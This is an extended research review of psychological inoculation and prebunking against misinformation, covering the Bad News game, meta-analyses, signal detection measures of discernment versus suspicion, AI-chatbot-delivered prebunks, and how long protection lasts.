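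In the second experiment, the petition lowered estimates by ten points among participants who had not been inoculated and by about three among those who had. Across all participants, this difference was not quite statistically significant. The evidence was firmer that the inoculation protected strong supporters of free markets, whose belief in the consensus the petition damaged most. That result is plausible, but it rests on an interaction between three factors in an experiment with about 100 people per group.

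### A game about making fake news

The online game *Bad News*, by Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, addresses misinformation in general rather than one disputed fact. Unlike McGuire's refutations, it doesn't answer arguments. Players build a fake news outlet by choosing what to post, gaining followers for successful posts and losing credibility for posts that are too obviously absurd. Along the way they practise six techniques: impersonating a person or organization, stirring up emotion, polarizing an audience, inventing conspiracy theories, discrediting critics and trolling. The examples are exaggerated and funny, which keeps the dose weak.

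Researchers have tested the game in two ways. In a pre-post test, players rate the reliability of social media posts before and after playing. Roozenbeek and van der Linden ran such a test in 2019, and players rated manipulative posts as less reliable afterwards. Without a control group, however, researchers can't tell how much of the change came from the game and how much came from rating posts twice or from players guessing what the researchers hoped to find. In a controlled test, other participants do something unrelated instead, such as playing Tetris, and the researchers compare the two groups.

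Both kinds of test mostly measure how people rate posts that researchers have selected, usually within minutes of playing. Lower ratings for manipulative posts are a good sign only if ratings for honest posts do not also fall. A later reanalysis of the game studies casts doubt on whether players become any better at telling the two apart.

### Belief and sharing across 42 studies

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, pooled 42 controlled studies of inoculation against misinformation, with 42,530 participants in all. They calculated separate averages for false items, true items and the difference between the two.

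They also checked for publication bias. If small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished, the published results are skewed. A method called trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing and recalculates the average as if they had been included.

| Outcome | Studies | Average *d* | *d* after trim-and-fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in false items | 31 | −0.36 | −0.14 (not significant) |
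| Belief in true items | 26 | 0.20 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Discernment in belief | 12 | 0.20 | No change |
| Willingness to share false items | 12 | −0.35 (not significant) | No change |
| Willingness to share true items | 11 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Discernment in sharing | 8 | 0.18 | No change |

The uncorrected averages are encouraging. Inoculated people believed false items less and true items slightly more, whereas blanket suspicion would have lowered belief in both. But the effect on false items, which most of the studies set out to find, shrinks by more than half after the correction. The corrected figure is a rough estimate because the correction added 14 hypothetical studies to the 31 real ones, and the method is less reliable when results vary as much as they did here. Still, the published average of −0.36 probably overstates the effect.

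The gain for true items depends heavily on the type of message and the topic. Messages about particular content raised belief in true information by 0.40, while messages about techniques raised it by a negligible 0.04. Climate studies showed a larger gain (0.57) than studies of health (0.05) or policy (0.06). Lu and colleagues included both of the 2017 climate-consensus papers in this analysis, and some messages in those papers told people the fact that the researchers then asked about. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from teaching people a true fact, which is worthwhile but doesn't show that they can recognize other true claims.

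Inoculation probably makes people slightly less willing to share falsehoods, although the average effect for false items is not statistically significant. A single extreme study seems to explain the lack of significance. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the average with each study left out in turn, one omission changed it from −0.35 to −0.12 and made it clearly significant. These results measure intentions stated in a survey, where sharing has no consequences and no friends are watching.

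Discernment is the most relevant outcome for people who will meet both true and false claims, and the effect on it remained after the correction. However, all 12 studies of discernment in belief come from five articles that van der Linden co-wrote. His team's results for false items were no better than other researchers' (−0.29 against −0.41), so there is no obvious sign of favourable reporting, but the same comparison can't be made for discernment.

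Results also varied with study design. Studies that measured people both before and after the intervention found a larger drop in belief in false items (−0.53) than studies that measured them only afterwards (−0.21), but a smaller improvement in discernment (0.09 versus 0.26). Lu and colleagues suggest that answering the same questions twice may give people practice. Other differences between the two groups of studies could also explain the pattern.

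Passive inoculation did better than active on true items, but this finding is hard to use because of how the researchers sorted the studies. They counted graphics and courses as passive, and videos and games as active, because videos and games are more likely to make people respond. By the usual definition, watching a video is passive, and that includes the 90-second videos researchers later tested on YouTube. Few studies have compared the two forms directly, according to the APA consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues.

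### Twenty tweets in twelve countries

Most of these experiments expose people to a short attack soon after the inoculation. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) used a much harder test, showing participants 20 real tweets in a row that attacked climate science or policy. One tweet called climate change a hoax devised by the UN, and others claimed that green energy was ruining families or that elites wanted ordinary people to eat bugs.

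The experiment had 6,816 participants in eight groups. One group saw neither tweets nor inoculation, one saw only the tweets, and six read an inoculation first. All six inoculations opened with the same warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to make scientists look divided and climate action look useless. They then differed in what they asked the reader to remember:

- that climate scientists almost unanimously agree
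- that climate scientists are trustworthy
- that climate action has costs as well as benefits
- that protecting the planet is a moral duty
- that one should ask how accurate a claim is
- that climate-friendly habits, such as cycling past a traffic jam, feel good

People who saw the tweets without an inoculation felt less positive about climate action than people who saw none of them (by 0.33 standard deviations) and believed less strongly that climate change is real (by 0.19). They were also worse at sorting 20 true and false headlines about the climate (by 0.14) and completed less of a task in which accurate work led to the planting of real trees (by 0.24).

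The inoculations prevented very little of this. None had a significant effect on belief in climate change or on the tree-planting task. Tests showed that any protection of people's feelings about climate action was smaller than 0.20, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a worthwhile effect. The tweets had lowered those feelings by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The most promising inoculation, the message about good feelings, prevented roughly 2.4 points of that drop, but this result was only suggestive.

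The exception was the accuracy message, whose readers sorted about 0.36 more headlines correctly out of 20, roughly offsetting the drop the tweets had caused. They improved only on false headlines that argued against climate action. Spampatti and colleagues also found that the six messages had not made people more likely to call headlines false in general.

The inoculations had appeared more effective after the first tweet. By then, the uninoculated group's feelings about climate action had dipped, while the inoculated groups' feelings had hardly moved. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences were small (0.09 to 0.17). The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups in how their feelings changed over the 20 tweets, so the results don't establish that the protection wore off. The inoculations may have had a tiny effect throughout.

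Five of the six messages increased people's reported motivation to resist persuasion. The moral message increased it most, by 0.26, but did not reliably protect people. This counts against the idea that motivation is the missing factor, which had become more appealing when Banas and Richards proposed measuring motivation directly.

Defenders of inoculation could argue that these inoculations were weak. They warned of misleading tactics in general terms, but most did not refute an example. Asking someone to imagine a pleasant bike ride, for example, does not answer the claim that wind power destabilizes the electricity grid. If an inoculation must include a refuted example, several of the six are closer to forewarnings with some encouragement added. Participants also only read the messages, and Spampatti and colleagues acknowledge that videos or activities might have engaged them more.

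The reply is weakest for the consensus message, which resembled the 2017 messages and countered the claim that scientists disagree, but still failed. However, the studies measured different outcomes. The earlier experiments found their clearest effects on people's estimates of scientific agreement, which the 12-country study did not measure. They found much weaker effects on belief in climate change itself, so a message can correct the estimate without much changing a person's other opinions on the subject.

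The 12-country study is also the better guide to attacks that go on for a while and keep changing the subject. A chatbot conversation can do both, and the user may get no second warning after the first few answers.

### Chatbots as teachers

Writing a separate refutation for every rumour takes time, and a fixed text can't answer a reader's questions. In two experiments, researchers tried to solve these problems by having a language model deliver the prebunk. The misinformation in both came in ordinary written articles, so the experiments didn't test whether anything protects people from misleading AI outputs.

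For the larger experiment, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 American presidential election. They assigned each participant one of two topics: non-citizens voting, or dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. The treatment group received a prebunk of two rumours on that topic, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The control group received AI-written material about planning when to vote and about the voting rights of people with felony convictions. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims, and rated their agreement with the rumour from 0 to 10.

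The prebunk lowered agreement by 0.32 points, from a starting average of about 4.7. The control group moved slightly towards the rumour after reading the articles, and the treatment group moved slightly away from it. The immediate effect was about the same size for Democrats, Independents and Republicans, even though Republicans had started much more inclined to believe the rumours.

In the week after the election, 4,385 of the participants answered the questions again. The prebunk's effect on belief in the rumour persisted but fell to 0.20 points. The prebunk had also initially raised confidence that votes across the country would be counted accurately by 0.16 points, but this gain was no longer distinguishable from zero in the second survey. By then the Republican candidate had won, and Republicans' confidence in the count had risen by far more than the prebunk had raised it.

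Participants also became less inclined to believe rumours on the topic they had not been assigned, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 in the second survey. This is an example of the umbrella protection that McGuire's followers hoped for, though it only had to extend to a similar topic, since both concern election fraud. The effect was, a little oddly, larger than for the rumours the prebunk had refuted, possibly because participants had just read two articles promoting the assigned rumours and none promoting the others.

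The prebunk was either an article or a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot followed a script in which it introduced each rumour, gave the same facts as the article, asked for a reaction and answered questions. The researchers had predicted that chatting would work better than reading. In a simple version of their analysis, the article reduced agreement with the rumour by 0.66 points and the chatbot by 0.29. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and only 624 people had been given the article, against 4,808 for the chatbot. This is not enough to conclude that the article worked better, but there is no sign that the conversation was worth the extra effort.

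One reason may be that a conversation needs the user's cooperation. Nearly a third of the people assigned to the chatbot sent it fewer than three messages. When Linegar and colleagues excluded them and people who had barely looked at the article, the overall effect rose from 0.32 to 0.46 points. People who stay for a conversation may differ from those who leave, so 0.32 is the fairer estimate of the effect when an organization offers a prebunk to the public.

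The smaller experiment tested MindFort, a system that asked more of its users. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, went back to McGuire's 15-point scale and to beliefs that most people already hold, about exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. They recruited 65 people and analysed the results of 61. Each participant went through all four topics, with a different treatment for each one:

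- reading an essay in support of the belief
- writing short refutations of four misconceptions, using outside sources but no AI
- discussing the misconceptions with a chatbot called Forty
- no treatment

The chatbot Forty, which also ran on GPT-4o, began by defending a misconception and asking the participant for evidence against it. If the answer was weak, it pressed for a better one. When one participant asked for sources, it declined and explained that searching for them would be better practice. This approach is a sensible response to the trouble McGuire's students had writing defences without help.

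After the treatment, participants read a persuasive essay that argued against the belief and misused citations. Their certainty fell by 2.18 points with no treatment, 1.80 after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after the chatbot conversation. The chatbot was significantly better than no treatment but not significantly better than reading or writing, and the four conditions did not differ significantly overall.

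Szabó and colleagues then adjusted for how easily each person was swayed, by subtracting the change in the untreated condition from the change in each of the others. After this adjustment, the chatbot did significantly better than both reading and writing. The adjustment alone shouldn't change the result, because every participant went through every condition. The same untreated change is subtracted from a person's chatbot and reading results, so it cancels out when the two are compared.

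A likelier explanation is that the researchers removed outliers, excluding different scores from different analyses. Other figures also support this explanation. Certainty rose by 0.24 points during the chatbot conversation and fell by 0.50 after the hostile essay, which should be a net fall of about a quarter of a point, but the reported overall fall is 1.35 points. The 0.50 figure may therefore depend heavily on which participants were counted.

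The researchers also fitted a model that allowed for differences between people and between topics, which matters because some beliefs were much easier to shake than others. In that model, the chatbot reduced the loss of certainty by 0.32 points compared with no treatment, and reading a plain supportive essay reduced it by 0.45, but neither effect was statistically significant. Several participants said arguing with Forty had made them think more deeply, and one admitted losing a little confidence in the belief the chatbot was supposed to protect.

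## Does prebunking make people more discerning, or only more suspicious?

When people believe false headlines less after a prebunk, they may have become better at telling true from false, or they may have started to doubt everything they read.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no judgements from uncertain evidence, separates discernment from suspicion. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every flicker on the screen will miss fewer aircraft than a more cautious operator, but will raise more false alarms. The two may be equally good at telling an aircraft from static, and differ only in how much evidence they want before they report one.

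### Hits, false alarms and a worked example

In research on misinformation, accepting a true item is a hit and accepting a false item is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of true items that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false items that they accept. (Some writers, including Stafford, count catching a false item as the hit. This changes the labels but gives the same measure of discernment.)

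Signal detection theory assumes that each item seems true to the reader to some degree. True items seem truer on average, but the two groups overlap, since some true stories sound absurd and some false ones sound sensible. The reader accepts every item that seems true enough to pass a cut-off. Discernment, *d′* ("d prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a higher *c* means more suspicion.

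*How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), a published plan for a meta-analysis, gives the formulas:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. *d′* is zero if people accept true and false items equally often, and *c* is positive if they wrongly reject true items more often than they wrongly accept false ones.

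Suppose that before training, people accept 70 per cent of true items and 40 per cent of false ones. The two z values are 0.52 and −0.25, so *d′* is about 0.8. The table shows this starting point and two possible results.

| | True items accepted | False items accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After training that breeds suspicion | 56% | 26% | 0.79 | 0.25 |
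| After training that improves discernment | 70% | 26% | 1.17 | 0.06 |

Both kinds of training reduce belief in false items by 14 points. A study that reported only this figure would make them look equally successful, although the first kind teaches people nothing about which items to doubt.

The criterion, *c*, also rises a little in the last row because people now say "false" more often overall, even though they accept as many true items as before. A small rise in *c* therefore isn't a bad sign on its own, and it is sensible to check whether people accept fewer true items.

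The effect of added suspicion depends on how many of the items people see are true. If half of 100 items are true, people in the example make 35 mistakes both before training and after becoming more suspicious, because they accept fewer false items but reject more true ones. If 90 of the 100 are true, added suspicion raises their mistakes from 31 to about 42. Improved discernment would lower the 31 only to about 30, since there are few false items to catch. The second case is probably closer to ordinary news reading, and the same arithmetic applies to a chatbot whose answers are mostly accurate.

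Clayton and colleagues (2020) found that a general warning about misleading information on social media, a forewarning in this report's terms, reduced people's belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) cite this result in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* and argue that disbelieving the truth can do more harm than believing a falsehood. For example, they say, someone who rejects the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may refuse one, while someone who believes that 5G towers cause COVID-19 will at worst vandalize a tower. The example is somewhat selective, since many falsehoods are also about vaccines, but the argument is still a good reason to measure both kinds of error.

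### Why subtracting averages isn't enough

A common shortcut is to subtract the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones. This at least accounts for the true items, but greater suspicion can still look like better discernment.

For example, suppose people accept 95 per cent of true items and 60 per cent of false ones, and then raise their cut-off by half a standard deviation without learning anything. They now accept 87 per cent of true items and 40 per cent of false ones. The gap has grown from 35 points to 47 because most of the true items seemed true enough to pass the higher cut-off as well, but *d′* is still about 1.4.

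Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) make this objection to the field's common difference scores in *Re-examining the bad news game*. Lu and colleagues found an average gain in discernment of 0.20 across 12 studies. If that gain was calculated from differences between ratings, some of it could be suspicion.

### The games, reanalysed

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data from five papers, four about *Bad News* and one about *Go Viral!*, a similar five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. In one of the *Bad News* papers, from 2020, the researchers collected ratings of three true tweets and 18 false ones but left the true ones out of their published analysis.

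Because participants had rated items from 1 to 7, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham could use the full scale in their reanalysis instead of reducing each answer to a yes or no. They took each point on the scale in turn as the lowest rating that counted as "true" and calculated the hit rate and false alarm rate. Plotting these pairs gives a curve, and the area under it measures discernment, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The area equals the probability that a person will rate a random true item above a random false one, with ties counting as half. Unlike *d′*, it doesn't require impressions of truth to follow two bell curves of equal width.

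In the first study, from 2019, discernment did improve after the game, with the area under the ROC curve rising from 0.88 to 0.91 among 13,564 players. However, the study used only two true items, that Donald Trump wanted to build a wall between the United States and Mexico and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players rated these 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game. The researchers had invented the false items, such as a story that a salary dispute would delay the new season of *Game of Thrones*. Even a very suspicious player would probably recognize the wall item as true, so any new suspicion would mostly lower ratings of the false items and look like better discernment.

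The 2020 study used much less famous true items, including one about the Super Bowl's television ratings. The area under the ROC curve rose only from 0.73 to 0.75, which was not a significant change, and players rated both true and false items as less reliable after the game.

Across all the studies, discernment improved by 0.17 standard deviations among players and by 0.09 in control groups, who played *Tetris* or did nothing. The difference of 0.08 was not significant. Suspicion increased by 0.57 among players and by 0.16 in control groups, a significant difference.

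The result for discernment is less decisive than the paper's title suggests. The reported test implies a margin of error of about ±0.3 around the 0.08, so the true gain could be as large as the one Lu and colleagues reported. The reanalysis therefore shows that the games' developers had not demonstrated better discernment, but it leaves open whether the games can produce it. The evidence for more suspicion is stronger, but the measure of suspicion, like *c* in the worked example, rises whenever people say "false" more often. It therefore also rose in the 2019 study, where ratings of true items hardly changed.

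### Where the suspicion might come from

The game might remind players that fake news exists and lead them to demand more evidence for everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also consider whether the tests themselves cause the suspicion. When 18 of 21 items are false, a participant who notices has good reason to say "false" more often on the second test. Van der Linden and colleagues also suggest that general scepticism may be an artefact of study design.

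This can explain only part of the result. Control participants rated similarly unbalanced sets of items, and their suspicion increased much less. *Go Viral!* also made players more suspicious in a study with equal numbers of true and false items.

A third explanation, more awkward for technique-based inoculation, is that honest journalism also uses some of the techniques that the games teach players to spot. For example, researchers who examined COVID-19 coverage in six reputable American newspapers found it highly polarized, and ordinary headlines often use frightening or emotional words. A player may learn to recognize emotional appeals correctly but then wrongly conclude that a story is false because it contains one.

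### New experiments

A reanalysis is limited to the items the original studies chose, so new data are more informative. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications by teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada. The 353 participants played either *Bad News* or *Tetris*, and rated eight true and 24 false tweets before and after playing. All four teams found that *Bad News* reduced belief in false tweets. But belief in true tweets fell almost as much, by 0.51 standard deviations compared with 0.58 for false tweets. The data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on discernment than if it had one.

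This is good independent evidence because the teams had no stake in either side and changed many details, including the wording of the rating scales. However, three-quarters of the tweets were still false, and all the participants were psychology students.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, also collected new data from 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Each type of intervention had two versions. Everyone then rated three true and two false claims on a four-point scale.

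In the United States, five of the six treatments reduced belief in false claims, by between 0.14 and 0.37 points. Four also reduced belief in true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, four treatments reduced belief in true claims, but only the two fact-checking treatments significantly reduced belief in false ones. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was significant. By the simple subtraction measure, only fact-checking in the United States improved discernment.

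None of the six treatments in this study was an inoculation, although Stafford cites it as independent confirmation that inoculation makes people more suspicious without making them more discerning. The treatment closest to ordinary prebunking, a list of tips for spotting fake news, was an exception to the general pattern because it did not significantly reduce belief in true claims in either the United States or Poland. There were few reliable differences between treatments, so that exception may be due to chance. The study is useful evidence that talking about misinformation can make people more sceptical in general, but it provides little evidence about McGuire's method.

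An experiment by Iyengar and colleagues with 1,002 people in India seemed to contradict the critics. Discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations after participants played *Bad News*, even in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis of the data. But participants saw different headlines before and after the game, always in the same order, so the second set might just have been easier. The experiment also had no control group.

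Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and gave half of them the headlines in the reverse order. Neither discernment nor suspicion changed significantly. If the second set was easier, the participants who saw the headlines in the original order should have improved, but they did not, so the original result remains unexplained. The headlines were older by the time of the new study, and with only two true headlines in each set, a single headline could affect the result considerably.

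Seabrooke and her co-authors suggest that the game fails to improve discernment because it teaches players to recognize false news and hardly mentions what true news looks like. Feedback on both kinds might help. In a 2024 experiment with 2,558 people, players who also did feedback exercises became slightly more discerning, by 0.06 standard deviations, while those who only played the game did not.

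### Two large syntheses that disagree

Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them generally more suspicious.

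*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reports the reverse. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, including ones that no single experiment tested against each other, and it uses individual participants' answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation, media literacy training, and an exercise in which people wrote a letter to an older relative all made people more likely to call information false but did not improve discernment. Paying people for correct answers improved discernment without making them more suspicious. This suggests that some mistakes in these studies come from lack of effort, which lessons about manipulation techniques may not fix.

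The results disagree partly because few people in the network meta-analysis received inoculation. According to its supplement, they made up only 729 of the 19,260 participants in the main analysis. An extended analysis included 2,711, plus 1,466 who received inoculation with feedback. Almost twice as many as those two groups combined, 7,894, received media literacy training. All 33 experiments in the analysis by Simchon and colleagues tested inoculation, so their analysis has far more data on this question, even allowing for the people in control groups.

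The network meta-analysis also discarded midpoint answers on scales with an odd number of points, because they are neither "true" nor "false", and excluded participants whose data were then incomplete. This removed 27.68 per cent of participants. People who choose the midpoint are often unsure, and they may be the ones a prebunk can help. If the training changes how often people choose the midpoint, excluding these people could also make the groups less comparable.

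The positive synthesis has a different weakness. Stafford points out that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group, whose leading figures, van der Linden and Lewandowsky, also helped write the synthesis. Their data and code are open and they registered their analysis in advance, so he isn't accusing them of manipulating the results. He worries that the experiments may share a flaw that more data can't remove. For instance, if the false items all carry exaggerated signs of manipulation, people can learn to spot them without getting better at judging real news.

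Differences in who ran the studies can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because the five papers Modirrousta-Galian and Higham analyzed came from the same group. The two analyses of that group's work may not conflict on discernment, since a small benefit could easily go undetected in five papers and become clear in 33 experiments. Their findings on suspicion are harder to reconcile, because one analysis found a clear increase and the other found none.

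Whether a study finds that inoculation makes people more suspicious probably depends on its choice of test items, and may depend heavily on a few tweets. In a 2020 study with two sets of tweets, *Bad News* made players more suspicious of one set (by 0.39 standard deviations) but not noticeably of the other (0.07). Before the game, players had been less sure which tweets in the first set were true. When Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and a colleague tested players on a larger collection of true and false items that had circulated online, *Bad News* changed neither discernment nor suspicion.

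Inoculation probably helps people somewhat with the kind of items its developers use. The case that it helps them judge the truth of ordinary news is weaker, because independent tests of inoculation games have mostly failed to find this benefit.

### Spotting manipulation and spotting falsehood

The studies also differ in what participants judge. In some, participants judge whether an item is accurate. In others, they judge whether it is reliable or manipulative, or identify which technique it uses. These judgments can easily differ, since a headline like "Hundreds feared dead as flood destroys town" is emotional but may be accurate.

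The 90-second videos and their shorter successors are best at teaching people to recognize manipulation techniques. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026), three 50-second videos about scapegoating, discrediting opponents and taking things out of context made people better at recognizing manipulative posts, naming the technique and deciding what to share. The 20-second versions still helped people recognize the techniques, but mostly did not help them tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* describes a video about emotional manipulation as well replicated because it reliably helps people judge how emotional a post is. None of these outcomes measures whether people can tell what is true.

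Pennycook and colleagues (2024) tested people's ability to spot manipulation separately from their ability to judge truth, in five studies with 7,286 participants. Inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people spot it but did not improve their judgement of what was true. That judgement improved only when the researchers combined the inoculation with an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to think about whether a claim is true. Apparently, people needed both to recognise the manipulation and to remember to consider whether the claim was true.

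Recognizing manipulation still helps users spot a slanted hotel recommendation, but it doesn't help them spot a wrong price. A message should be credited only for the kind of judgement it improves.

### A playbook without cynicism?

If people confuse persuasive language with falsehood, telling them that the two are different might help. Guo, Ye and colleagues tested this idea in October 2026 in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and sorted the strategies into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65 per cent of the claims. The collection contains only claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, most of which they rated false or misleading, so it can't show how common these strategies are in honest news.

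The experiment on people had 749 American participants in five groups. The group that got the full briefing read about the 13 groups of strategies, practised identifying them on three claims with feedback, and read a reminder that a persuasion strategy doesn't make a claim false. The other four groups got the strategies without the reminder, the reminder alone, an accuracy prompt, or nothing. Everyone then rated how believable they found seven true claims and 13 false ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. An AI model had written all the false claims.

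In the main analysis, the gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points (0.15 standard deviations) larger after the full briefing than after no briefing, but the difference was not significant. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment was more likely than not to miss an effect of 0.20, the size that Lu and colleagues found. In a secondary analysis of the area under the curve, which is less affected by changes in suspicion, the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one rose from 76 to 80 per cent, which was just significant.

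The briefing seemed to help more with unfamiliar subjects. It widened the gap by 0.42 points for claims on topics participants said they knew little about, and by only 0.04 for familiar ones. Guo and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, and it makes sense that people rely on a claim's style when they don't know the facts. But participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have affected those ratings, and the estimate for unfamiliar topics was very uncertain (0.03 to 0.80).

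The claim about cynicism has better support. The briefing barely changed belief in true claims, which averaged between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. Belief in false claims fell by 0.23 points, although the researchers had not planned that test. The last row of the worked example shows the same pattern on a much larger scale.

It is less clear that the reminder caused this, since belief in true claims also didn't fall among people who learned the strategies without it. The reminder mattered more when the researchers gave the same briefings to language models role-playing as American adults. One of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at separating true from false claims when it received the strategies alone, because it rated true claims as less believable. Adding the reminder reversed this. The full briefing also helped the models much more than people. It widened the gap by 1.29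 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, more than five times the average human gain.

People may not have used much of what they read. Those who received the full briefing named one of the strategies in 4.1 per cent of their explanations for how they rated false claims, compared with 1.3 per cent for those who received no briefing. The lesson was also demanding enough to put some participants off. Only 85 per cent of those assigned to learn the strategies finished the experiment, compared with 92 per cent of the others. Those who remained may therefore have been more motivated than average.

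## How long does the protection last, and does it hold in real social media feeds?

Most experiments on prebunking test people within minutes of the message. In everyday life, people may meet the manipulation days later, while scrolling through a feed and without having been asked to look for it. The AI-written prebunks of election rumours had lost more than a third of their effect by the week after the vote.

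### How fast the effect fades

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, ran five experiments with 11,759 participants in the United States to measure this decline. They tested three inoculations:

- a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, with a petition that makes scientists look divided as the later attack
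- the game *Bad News*
- a short video about emotionally manipulative language

Some participants also received a booster after about ten days. The table gives the difference from an uninoculated control group, in standard deviations. The video figures come from the last of the five experiments.

| Inoculation | Same day | 8 or 9 days later | 29 days later | 29 days later, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
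| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days and lost much less over the next three weeks. Maertens and colleagues compare this to a forgetting curve, which is steepest at the start. They found no sign of the early growth in protection that McGuire had predicted.

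The text's effect seems to last longer than the game's, but the two rows measure different things. The text's readers only had to remember the consensus figure it had given them. Remembering one number for a month is easier than recognizing six techniques in unfamiliar posts. Maertens and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the text and the game both taught techniques, and the text's effect faded faster. The game's players also rated only misleading posts for this analysis, so their suspicion may have faded as well as their skill.

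The evidence on video is harder to interpret. Maertens and colleagues write in their summary that a video can work for a month, but in their discussion they say that its effect lost significance within two weeks without a booster. The one-month figure comes from their last experiment, in which everyone rated a set of posts on the day they watched the video. Rating the posts also gave them practice, and the researchers say such tests can act as boosters. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* reports that other researchers saw the same video's effect decay within 48 hours. A month is probably optimistic for someone who watches the video once and never takes a test.

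### What a booster restores

The booster for the text was a second reading of the same text. At 29 days, people who had read it twice were further ahead of the control group than people who had read it once, but the difference between the two reading groups was not significant (0.19). The people who read it twice had also last seen it about three weeks before the test instead of four, which could explain some of their advantage.

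The game's booster was a five-minute version in which players practised three of the techniques again. Players who had the booster remembered the original game better than those who did not, by 0.54 standard deviations. The booster did not give players significant protection at 29 days, although with about 135 people per group the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

The video experiment is the most informative because it tested the two parts of an inoculation, the warning and the explanation, separately. One group watched the original video again. Another watched a "threat booster", which used emotional music and warned of manipulation without explaining how it works. A third watched a "memory booster", which explained the technique again without the alarm. At 29 days, the effect was 0.44 with the memory booster, 0.26 with the threat booster, 0.25 with the repeated video and 0.23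 with no booster, so only the memory booster made much difference. The threat booster, in effect a warning alone, did not significantly improve motivation to resist manipulation or memory of the video.

Maertens and colleagues conclude that how long an inoculation lasts depends more on memory than on motivation. People who remembered more tended to resist better, whichever format they had received. But attentive people may both remember a video better and judge posts better, so this pattern doesn't prove that memory provides the protection. The boosters are a better test, and their results fit the memory explanation poorly. Repeating the original video improved memory at least as much as the memory booster did (0.33 against 0.27), yet people who rewatched it were hardly better at spotting manipulation than people who got no booster.

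Many participants also dropped out. The text and game experiments lost nearly half of those due to return after a month, and the last video experiment lost 60 per cent. Maertens and colleagues report that a single viewing of the video kept 78 per cent of its original effect. That figure compares 5,703 people on the first day with the 2,220 who remained at the end. Those who remained had an average age of 53, compared with 46 in the two earlier video experiments, which recruited people in the same way.

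Dropout rates differed by less than ten percentage points between groups, so comparisons between them are probably fairly sound. The results are less safe to apply to the general public, because people who return for a third survey are likely to be more conscientious than most. Someone who reads a briefing once, when signing up for a chatbot, may well forget it sooner.

### Five videos in the laboratory

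The field evidence depends heavily on five 90-second videos about manipulation techniques, which Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. For each video, just under 1,100 Americans watched either the video or a clip about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Participants randomly saw either a manipulative or a neutral version of each post.

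Participants rated whether the post used the technique, whether it was trustworthy and whether they would share it. The table shows how many standard deviations each video added to the gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral posts.

| Technique in the video | Recognizing the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
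| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

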